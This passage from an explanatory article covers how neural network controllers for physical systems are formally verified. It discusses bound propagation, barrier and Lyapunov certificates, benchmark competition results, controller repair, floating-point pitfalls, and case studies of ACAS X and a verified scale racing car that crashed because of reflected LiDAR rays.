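Splitting the starting set reduces this error. For x in [1, 1.5], the same arithmetic gives [0.25, 1], and for x in [1.5, 2] it gives [0.5, 1.25]. Together they cover [0.25, 1.25], which lies above 0.2, and this proves that one step is safe from every starting state in [1, 2].

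A physical plant never follows an equation exactly, so models used in proofs usually include a disturbance, an unknown amount that can change the state at every step. If the disturbance in this example can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 (the range should be set by measurement), the result from two pieces widens to [0.15, 1.35] and the check is inconclusive again. With four pieces, the result is [0.275, 1.225], which proves safety.

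| Pieces | Next state, no disturbance | Next state, disturbance of ±0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [0, 1.5] | [−0.1, 1.6] |
| 2 | [0.25, 1.25] | [0.15, 1.35] |
| 4 | [0.375, 1.125] | [0.275, 1.225] |
| Exact answer | [0.5, 1] | [0.4, 1.1] |

Each end of the computed interval is off by half the width of a piece, so halving the width halves the error. With one state variable, this takes little computation. But a model of a quadrotor drone has twelve state variables, and cutting each range into four would produce 4¹² pieces, or about 17 million.

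Errors also build up over time. Without splitting, the simple method gives [−1.5, 1.5] after three steps of the undisturbed example, while the exact set is [0.125, 0.25]. The computed set keeps growing even though the exact set halves at every step.

### Verified, falsified or unknown

The exact set of states reachable after three steps also includes unsafe states. A run that starts at x = 1 goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The one-step proof is still correct, but a verifier checking three steps should find the property false and return this run as a counterexample. With the disturbance, the state can become unsafe in two steps, going from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.1.

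A verifier therefore returns one of three verdicts: "verified" if it proved the property for the model, "falsified" if it found a counterexample, and "unknown" if it did neither, because its sets were too large or it ran out of time. The first calculation in the example would count as "unknown", even though the step was safe.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier reaches these verdicts. The verifier first looks for a counterexample by taking a large batch of states and repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that brings it closest to a violation. If it finds none, it calculates bounds once for the whole box. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller and smaller pieces, calculating bounds for each piece and continuing to look for counterexamples. It stops when it has proved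 every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

### Straight lines in place of neurons

Splitting alone would be impractical for a network with hundreds of neurons, so verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN start from tighter bounds. They enclose each neuron's output between two linear functions of the input rather than two numbers, which keeps the link between state and action that the interval method discards.

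When the input to a ReLU neuron is certain to be positive, ReLU(x) = x and both bounding lines match the neuron exactly. They are also exact when the input is certain to be negative, because the output is zero. In the example, the input is always positive, so the verifier can substitute u = −x into the plant equation, simplify it to x⁺ = 0.5x, and obtain the exact answer [0.5, 1] without splitting.

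The difficult case is an input that can have either sign. If x lies between a and b, with a < 0 < b, then

`s·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ b(x − a)/(b − a)`

for any slope s from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's bent graph, and the lower line passes through the bend.

If the example starts with x in [−1, 2], the upper line is 2(x + 1)/3. The next state is x − 0.5·ReLU(x), and because of the minus sign, the upper line on the neuron gives the lower bound on the next state, x − (x + 1)/3 = (2x − 1)/3. This is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −1. The lower line gives an upper bound of (1 − 0.5s)x, which is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − s. With s = 1, the bounds are [−1, 1], which is the exact range of the next state. With s = 0, they are [−1, 2]. Simple intervals would give [−2, 2].

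The choice of slope therefore matters, and alpha-beta-CROWN can search for good slopes automatically. In a network with several layers, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until it has a linear function of the starting state. The minimum of a linear function over a box lies at a corner, so it is easy to find. Li and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much compute as one backward pass in ordinary neural network training.

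If the linear bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It splits the box in two, calculates new bounds for each half, discards every piece it can prove safe and splits the rest again. One rule for choosing the direction of the split is to multiply the box's width in each direction by the size of the matching coefficient in the linear bound, and cut in the direction with the largest product. Graphics processors (GPUs) can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Smaller pieces also make the neurons easier to bound. Cutting a ReLU neuron's input range of [−1, 2] at zero makes the neuron exactly linear on each side. A verifier can also split on a neuron directly, by assuming that its input is positive in one branch and negative in the other.

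### Certificates

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed length of time, unless the computed set stops growing. A certificate covers all time. It is a function of the state chosen so that an inequality about the current state and action implies safety or stability forever. The loop invariant for the braking car also proved safety for all time.

A barrier certificate is a function h that is zero or positive in a set of safe states and negative outside it. If the plant follows x′ = f(x, u) and π is the controller, the condition is

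`∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x)` wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some constant α > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes as the loop runs. On the edge of the safe set h is zero, so the inequality forbids any decrease and the state cannot leave. Further inside, h may decrease, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

For the car with an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s², a suitable barrier is h = d − v²/16, the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. During full braking, both terms fall at the same rate, so h stays constant and the inequality holds. If the road allows only 5 m/s², h changes at a rate of −0.375v, or −7.5 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s, and the condition fails at the edge of the safe set.

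A Lyapunov certificate proves that the state settles at a target. It is a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

`V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −κ·V(x)`

For continuous motion the corresponding condition is ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κ·V(x). In the one-neuron example with x in [0, 2], V = x² works with κ = 0.75, because halving x divides x² by four. So the controller is stable, but it settles at zero, which the example counts as unsafe. A Lyapunov function proves safety only if, for some level ρ, V is below ρ at every starting state and at least ρ at every unsafe state. Since V never rises, the system then cannot reach an unsafe state.

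If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, V still stays at or below ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ, because the decrease of at least κρ at V = ρ offsets the increase.

Checking a certificate means proving that an inequality holds at every point of a region, which branch-and-bound already does. But alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes, and the region where V is below ρ is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore check that at every point of a surrounding box, either V is at least ρ, or V shrinks as required and the next state is still in the box.

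Someone has to supply the certificate function V, and it isn't clear from a failed check whether the controller is bad or V was a poor choice. Researchers therefore often train the controller together with a second network that represents V. One approach repeatedly adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data. Another, called certified training, includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Li and colleagues report that, on a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained with counterexamples.

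### What the tools can verify in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, runs closed-loop verifiers on shared problems and identical hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach follow the plant's possible states using sets with curved or slanted boundaries. immrax used a fast interval method for cruise control and sets with slanted boundaries for the other benchmarks in its results. Selected times, in seconds, show how unevenly the tools perform. A dash means that the tool has no listed result.

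| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

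In the cruise control benchmark, the tools now need only seconds to prove that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes suddenly. The quadrotor is near the limit of what they can verify. CROWN-Reach had to split its starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each direction. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 s for ten seconds, so the error grows over 500 steps. Only CORA verified it, and only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the volume.

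The benchmark descriptions name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two problems, navigation and spacecraft docking. Other controllers learned by imitating a conventional one. The tools work however a network was trained, but the training method can make the proof much easier or harder. In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One of its two controllers learned from individual states in the standard way, and the other from whole sets of states, which rewards it for reacting similarly to similar situations. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first.

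The docking benchmark has remained unsolved for another year. Its controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set that CORA computes grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved shape of the safety limit, which is unique among the benchmarks, rather than to the plant or the controller.

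None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. Verifiers can handle larger networks when they check the network on its own, without the plant, and only have to determine whether its output is acceptable for every input in a region. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a separate competition for this problem, in which alpha-beta-CROWN came first of seven tools. The competition discourages guessing by giving 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

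*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a verifier from September 2026 that applies the methods for isolated networks to the closed loop. CLIPPER encloses the plant's equations between linear functions, just as other verifiers enclose neurons. The controller and plant calculations for all time steps then form one chain, and CLIPPER can pass linear bounds through the whole chain while preserving how later states depend on earlier ones. It can split the starting set, a neuron or the state at an intermediate time. In two tests with the same number of pieces, splitting both the starting set and intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

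Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not, for a total of 10 of 12, against eight for CORA. It did not solve the docking and quadrotor problems. Cruise control took CLIPPER 0.5 s and CORA 60 s. CORA was faster on the navigation task with standard training, at 265 s against 865 s, probably because CLIPPER stores its results as axis-aligned boxes. If a square set of states rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has twice its area, and boxing the result after each of ten such rotations would increase the area about a thousandfold.

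One benchmark in both sets of results shows that a verdict can depend on a small timing detail in the proof model. A controller has to bring a pendulum's angle into a certain range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this for a controller that updates its action every 0.05 s and holds it in between. In the model used with immrax, the action changes continuously, and the same network fails because a run from one corner of the starting set reaches the range too late. The property also fails in the version that Akinwande and colleagues use, where the pendulum itself moves in steps of 0.05 s. These verdicts are consistent because they concern different models, but at most one of the models can match the timing of a given physical pendulum. The first verdict alone would give an engineer no reason to suspect that the timing mattered.

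### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the network, but this changes its behaviour everywhere and may introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, published in November 2026, to change only the actions that prevent a proof. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, or cells, and output one fixed action in each. The controllers used in the paper are trained by gradient descent, like other neural networks, but the trained controller is a digital circuit made of small lookup tables. The verifier can look up the exact action for each cell, so it doesn't need to bound any neurons.

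ReachECO computes reachable sets forward in time until the current action in some cell could lead to an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action for that cell. If no action helps, the mistake happened earlier, so ReachECO goes back one control step and looks for a change that keeps the loop safe for two steps, then three, and so on. It can also record states from which nothing prevents an accident, to avoid searching them again.

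Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one set of actions that satisfies all the requirements and stays close to the original controller. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, provided the solver finds a consistent set of actions whenever one exists. They also prove that any controller the procedure returns is safe in the proof model for the stated time, though the procedure can also end with "unknown".

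In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all time. This took about 2 s when it was given the states that make a collision unavoidable, and about 19 s when it was given only the definition of a collision. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair. In the faster setting, ReachECO changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, while a method that alternates verification with retraining changed 97%. Retraining for 200,000 further steps without a verifier produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

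Kresse and colleagues also worked on the docking problem, using three controllers of their own. They used a larger starting region than the competition does and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it had docked. They obtained proofs for all three controllers, in 15 to 65 minutes. One controller needed no repair. Another had passed every simulated run but still needed changes in five cells. The third had failed in about 24% of runs from the starting region and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The competition's own docking network is still unverified, so this result supports designing controllers with verification in mind more than it shows progress in verifying existing ones.

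In a third task, with a car that steers in two dimensions, the original controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s and obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether those cells contained rare failures or the over-approximation was too coarse to prove the original controller safe. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a proof, as long as the changes are this small.

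ReachECO checks every replacement action against the model used in the proof, so it cannot correct an error in that model. In the cruise-control task, it mostly changes actions in states close to the boundary beyond which a collision is unavoidable. If the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes, that boundary is further from the car ahead, and some of the repaired actions come too late to prevent a collision.

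### Limits that better software cannot remove

Verifying a neural network is NP-complete even without the plant, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 (cited by Sasaki and colleagues). For ReLU networks, this roughly means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out in every case. Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons, so fifty such neurons have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Branch-and-bound usually has to try very few of them because linear bounds rule out large groups at once, but some networks will always require it to try a great many.

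Closed loops are even harder to verify. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a gear change or a controller that moves from cruising to braking. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Henzinger and others for the result that the question of exactly which states such a system can reach is, in general, undecidable. This is because a sufficiently general hybrid system can simulate a computer, using its continuous quantities as memory, and no program can decide for every program whether it will ever reach a given line.

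Therefore, no verifier for all hybrid systems can be sound, always finish and always answer yes or no. Sound tools sometimes answer "unknown" instead, and faster computers will not eliminate that verdict. The theorem applies to the whole class of systems, though, so it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular car. Engineers can often avoid the problem by simplifying the controller, limiting the time the proof covers or accepting a more cautious safe set.

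### The network on the chip

The calculations so far treat weights and actions as real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common double-precision format, the number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. If a computer that rounds down calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, the first addition gives 2⁵³ and the result is 0. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, the result is 1, which is what both sums equal in real arithmetic.

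*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) develops a general result from this example. Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, which guarantees that the limits contain the network's exact real-number output. But the car runs the floating-point version, and its chip may add the same numbers in a different order, particularly when it spreads the work over many parallel processors. For example, a verifier that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 obtains the limits [1, 1], but a chip that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ outputs 0.

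Szász and colleagues prove that if the hardware may add in any order, there is always some input, and some order for the verifier to follow, for which the verifier's bounds miss an output that the hardware can produce. Their proofs cover simple intervals and the linear bounds of the CROWN family, because both reduce to the same arithmetic when a neuron only adds constants. Having the verifier add in a sensible order, such as largest numbers first, does not solve the problem. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

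For a controller with moderate weights, the difference will usually be tiny compared with the uncertainty about tyres or brakes. It matters more if the supplier is malicious, because they could build a network that passes verification but behaves differently on the hardware where it runs.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a remedy. It stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, provided the total doesn't exceed the largest number the chip can store. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit, so a verifier can treat it as one more disturbance. In the one-neuron example, rounding the action to the nearest thousandth would shift the next state by at most 0.00025, well within the 0.05 margin of the proof with two pieces. Engineers who prefer floating-point numbers can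 fix the order, precision and rounding of the chip's calculations and have the verifier follow them exactly.

The lookup-table controllers that ReachECO repairs largely avoid the problem, because the verifier and the chip use the same circuit, bit for bit, but the verifier must still round outwards when it calculates how the plant moves.

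## How verification shows that a model is wrong

A safety proof shows that if certain premises are true, the closed loop never violates the safety property. If the proof is correct and the physical system still violates the property, at least one premise must be false. In their talk, Fulton and Platzer give two possible reasons why a program would fail despite a proof: either the proof was incorrect or the model was not accurate enough. An incorrect proof is unlikely when a computer has checked it, so a failure is mostly evidence that the model was not accurate enough.

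This inference does not identify which premise is false. Suppose the car with the 27 m braking point starts far enough away and still hits the obstacle. The road may be wet, but worn brakes, a slow computer or a sensor that overestimates the distance could cause the same crash. An investigator can use the premises to decide what to check, but still has to take measurements to find the cause.

A verifier only compares a controller with a set of equations, so it cannot detect by itself that the equations misdescribe the physical system. If engineers put the same wrong braking strength into the controller and the proof model, the verifier will still return "verified". Knowledge of the physical system has to come from measurement or an expert, and there are three main ways to combine it with a proof. First, a proof may fail until someone writes down a missing assumption, which an expert can then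 assess. Second, engineers can replay a counterexample in a more detailed simulator or on hardware. Third, a verified controller may fail on the physical system.

### Assumptions about pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners, to replace an older system, TCAS. It gives the pilot vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", using a large table of scores for each possible piece of advice. A computer calculated the scores by optimizing the expected outcome in a probabilistic model of two aircraft, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The objective resembles that of reinforcement learning, but the optimizer worked from a known model instead of learning by trial and error. Like a neural network, the table is far too large to check by reading.

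In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table indirectly. They first worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near collision. In a near collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and then compared the regions with the advice in the table.

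The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the pilot responds immediately. Suppose two aircraft in level flight are approaching each other, one 200 feet above the other, and ACAS X advises the upper one to climb. If the pilot responds at once, the vertical distance never drops below 200 feet, so the advice is safe.

Suppose the pilot takes three seconds to respond and may meanwhile accelerate downwards at up to a third of g, the acceleration due to gravity (32 ft/s²). In the worst case, the aircraft loses ½ × (g/3) × 3² = 48 feet before the pilot responds and is then descending at 32 ft/s. In the model, the pilot then accelerates upwards at g/4 or more. At g/4, the aircraft takes another four seconds to stop descending and loses another 64 feet. The total loss is about 113 feet, which leaves only 87 feet of vertical distance between the two aircraft. If they are within 500 feet of each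 other horizontally at that moment, this counts as a near collision.

Any attempt to prove the original region safe for this slower pilot will therefore fail. Engineers can either assume that pilots respond immediately or make the region smaller. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a theorem with a smaller region, in which the longest delay and the strongest acceleration during it are symbols rather than fixed numbers. The proof holds for any values, so engineers can insert measured ones. The ACAS X design uses a delay of up to five seconds for most advice, and up to three seconds when the system strengthens earlier advice.

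People already knew, without a theorem prover, that pilots take time to react. The proof attempt shows that this delay affects the conclusion, and by how many feet, but it can't show how long real pilots take. The Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment also included a pilot response time, but the value was wrong.

The ACAS X proofs make several other assumptions that an aviation expert can question: neither aircraft turns, the other aircraft (the intruder) never changes its vertical speed, the system knows all positions and speeds exactly, and the pilot follows the system's advice. The last assumption has failed before. The 2016 paper mentions a 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The proofs don't apply when a pilot follows air traffic control instead of the system.

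Later work relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot makes independent decisions and may interfere with the avoidance manoeuvre, perhaps out of confusion. The earlier proofs remain valid for intruders that do fly straight.

### Replaying counterexamples

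Jeannin and colleagues checked the table at 648,591,384,375 grid points, each a combination of distances, speeds, angles and previous advice. Assuming a three-second delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's advice was outside its safe region and some other advice would have been provably safe. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advice could be proved safe, so not all of them are safe. Aircraft encounter some of these situations much more often than others, so 2.3% is not the probability of bad advice in flight.

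In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 180 ft/s, so they will meet in about 22 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 50 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both keep their vertical speeds, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys immediately, the aircraft gains about 155 more feet while levelling off. The intruder descends about 1,110 feet before they meet and passes 66 feet below, which is a near collision.

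A verifier can show that this advice conflicts with the equations, but not whether the table or the equations are wrong. Inspecting the table showed that a major cause was inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and work began on improving them. Someone might have found the problem without a proof. In 2016, Jeannin and colleagues described a very similar case that the ACAS X team had independently found by testing in simulation.

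Other counterexamples showed that the proof model was at fault. The model required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can update its advice every second. To avoid disturbing the pilot, ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep getting closer. The system's designers therefore regarded many counterexamples as false alarms. When the researchers ran counterexamples as test encounters on the full system, later advice resolved many of them.

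The researchers then proved a second theorem, under which advice is acceptable if later advice can still prevent a near collision. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to 32 million if pilots hardly accelerate before they respond, or to 899 million if they may accelerate at up to g/2. Both lower counts assume the longest delays in the comparison. The researchers say the g/2 assumption may be unrealistic. Which count is more relevant depends on how pilots actually fly, which cannot be calculated from the table.

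One of the remaining cases looks more serious. Both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher, 1,500 feet away and descending faster. ACAS X advises the pilot to keep descending. It can later advise only a slightly faster descent, so the intruder catches up vertically while the aircraft are close horizontally. Advice to climb would have been safe. The researchers passed such cases to the designers for further tests.

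The designers could answer questions because the verification was part of the development project. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) came from the group that had been the project's independent verification and validation team since 2013. Billions of counterexamples would have been of little use without people who could tell a false alarm from a fault in the table.

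The comparison was a test rather than a proof. It took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers and covered only the grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that they assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft. All the replays were in simulation, so they could reveal disagreements between the proof model and the full system, but not errors about real aircraft that both shared.

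A replay can also reveal an error in the simulator, as it did in Prebet and colleagues' study of the highway car. They based their proof model on a written specification, which the simulator was supposed to match. Under the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate program then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. A car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The researchers found this by examining the software themselves, not with a verifier.

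They changed the configuration and trained a new network that could brake directly. Their verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network's action could lead to a crash. In the simulator, they replayed a representative state from each region. This produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front braked hard.

The counterexamples were traced to the training simulator. Its other cars rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The network had also trained with full braking power, although the specification allowed for less. In a separate test with weaker brakes and a car in front that braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The proof showed only that such crashes were possible under the specification. Concluding that the simulator was unrealistic also requires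 knowing that drivers sometimes brake hard.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network in traffic where hard braking was common. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. In replays, 181 of these led to crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 led to crashes when the car in front braked hard, even if the controlled car braked as hard as it could. According to the theorem, braking should have prevented all of these crashes, so a premise of the proof had to be false in the simulator.

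The proof assumed that cars move continuously, but the simulator advanced in short steps and treated the speed as constant during each. For a car braking from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², with ten steps per second, this method gives a stopping distance of 26 m instead of 25 m. With a hundred steps per second, the error shrinks to 10 cm. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, the crashes during full braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's choices remained. Real cars do move continuously, so the proof model was right and the simulator was wrong. Prebet and colleagues warn that the proof model is not always right when the two disagree. They could justify trusting theirs over the simulator because they had a written specification, which many projects lack.

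### A verified racing car that crashed

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested verified controllers on a physical F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car had to drive along a hallway and turn right at a corner. It measured distances with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser beams and times their reflections. A neural network turned the measurements into a steering angle ten times a second, while the throttle stayed constant.

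The proof model had two parts. A bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel, described the motion:

`x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  v′ = 1.633·(0.2·(u − 4) − v),  θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45`

Here x and y give the car's position, v its speed in m/s, θ its heading, δ the steering angle and u the throttle. The constants come from measurements of the car. With the throttle fixed at 16, the speed approaches 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 m/s, so the car moves up to 24 cm between steering decisions. The equations omit sideways slip, which is small at this speed and which most verifiers could not handle.

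The other part predicted the LiDAR measurements. If a wall is at a perpendicular distance w and a beam leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the measured distance should be w/cos φ. For a wall 0.75 m away, this gives 4.3 m at 80 degrees and 4.8 m at 81 degrees, so a small uncertainty in the car's heading can cause a large uncertainty in the network's input. The formula assumes that every beam returns from the first wall it hits.

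A full scan has 1,081 beams, called rays, but the main experiment used only 21 to make verification feasible. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve such controllers in simulation, six with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and TD3 uses two critics to make training more stable. Each controller had two layers of either 64 or 128 neurons. During training, a controller earned 10 points for every step without a crash, lost points for steering sharply outside the turns, and lost 100 points for crashing.

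The safety property required a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take the corner and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway. Verisig, a closed-loop verifier, split the starting range into small pieces and proved the property for five of the six TD3 controllers and two of the six DDPG controllers. It ran out of time on the other four DDPG controllers and crashed on the remaining TD3 controller, so these five verdicts were "unknown", not "falsified". Verisig spent only about 10% of its computing time on the network and most of the rest on the plant, especially on working out which wall each ray could hit.

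The researchers then ran each controller ten times, for seven seconds each, in a physical hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They did this once with most reflective surfaces covered and once with the hallway unmodified, for a total of 240 runs. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall. Grouped by algorithm and verdict, the numbers of safe runs were:

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
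| --- | --- | --- |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Cars running the verified controllers crashed in 6 runs in the covered hallway and 23 in the unmodified one, although the proofs ruled out coming within 0.3 m of a wall. If each car started in the permitted range and Verisig made no mistake, each crash shows that another premise of the proof was false in that run.

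In the covered hallway, verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%), so the verification result did not predict which controllers would crash. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance there. About 90% of all runs in that hallway were safe, which suggests that the proof model was fairly accurate when few rays were reflected.

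In the unmodified hallway, verified controllers were safe in 67% of runs and the others in 58%, but this is because most of the verified controllers were trained with TD3 and most of the others with DDPG. All six TD3 controllers were safe in nine runs out of ten, whether verified or not. Among the DDPG controllers, the two verified ones were safe in 2 of 20 runs, while two that Verisig could not verify were each safe in 8 of 10. Two verified controllers are too few to conclude that verified controllers are less safe, but the results don't suggest that verification predicted safety in this hallway.

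How hard a controller is to verify may be more informative than whether it passes. Verisig verified the TD3 controllers by splitting the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, but needed 0.2 cm pieces for the two DDPG controllers it verified. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that networks that need smaller pieces may be more sensitive to input changes, which would explain why the verified DDPG controllers did so badly when the input was wrong. But those two were the only verified controllers that needed smaller pieces, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of piece size from that of the training algorithm. The two unverified DDPG controllers that did well also don't fit the pattern.

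### Tracing the crashes to reflected rays

The proofs ruled out crashes by a verified controller as long as their premises were true, so the researchers could look for the cause of a crash in the model. With an unverified controller, the network might have steered badly in a situation that the model described correctly. The scans recorded before crashes showed gaps where there should have been walls, which the network could treat as openings. When a ray hits a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away from the sensor, and the LiDAR then reports no obstacle in that direction.

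Covering the shiny surfaces was a good test of this explanation because it did not change the car, the controllers or the shape of the hallway. Crashes fell from 44 to 11 in 120 runs. Almost all of the improvement came from the DDPG controllers, whose safe runs rose from 22 to 54 out of 60. The TD3 controllers had 54 safe runs in the unmodified hallway and 55 in the covered one. They evidently tolerated most of the missing rays, so their good record did not show that the LiDAR model was correct.

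The researchers also reproduced the fault in the simulator by randomly removing five rays near the corner. One verified DDPG controller, which had crashed in all ten physical runs in the unmodified hallway, was safe in 24% of simulated runs. An unverified DDPG controller, safe in four of ten physical runs, was safe in 51% of simulated runs. Two verified TD3 controllers, each safe in nine of ten physical runs, were safe in 75% and 83%. The percentages differ from the physical results, but they show that missing rays alone can cause crashes and affect the DDPG controllers more.

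An engineer with an unverified controller could have recorded the scans, covered the surfaces and found the same fault. Verification narrowed the search, and it would have helped more if the cause had been harder to see in the data. Knowing the cause did not immediately lead to a better controller. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train networks that could handle missing rays, but did not succeed with the algorithms they used.

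### A proof that includes bad scans

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used recordings from 115 of the physical runs to build a model of the faulty LiDAR. They kept the original formula for an ideal scan and added a neural network that predicts, from the car's position and heading, which of the 21 rays will be reflected. The model then sets the measurements for those rays to the maximum range of 5 m. They chose a network that makes a yes-or-no decision for each ray because a reading can jump from the true distance to the maximum, and a network with a continuous output would reproduce these jumps badly.

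Waite and colleagues checked the model by comparing simulated crashes with physical ones for four of the original controllers. In the version of the model they later used for verification, three controllers that had been safe in 80%, 90% and 90% of physical runs were safe in 88%, 92% and 98% of simulated runs. The fourth was safe in none of its physical runs but in 29% of simulated ones. The model therefore ranks the worst controller correctly, but all four look safer in simulation than they were on the physical system. Waite and colleagues describe all four as already verified, although Verisig had timed out on two of them in the 2019 results.

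They then trained another small network, a denoiser, to restore the missing distances before the scan reaches the controller. Verisig proved that one TD3 controller with the denoiser takes the corner safely under the modelled faults from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range. The proof was split into 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each on average, or nearly three years of computing if run one after another.

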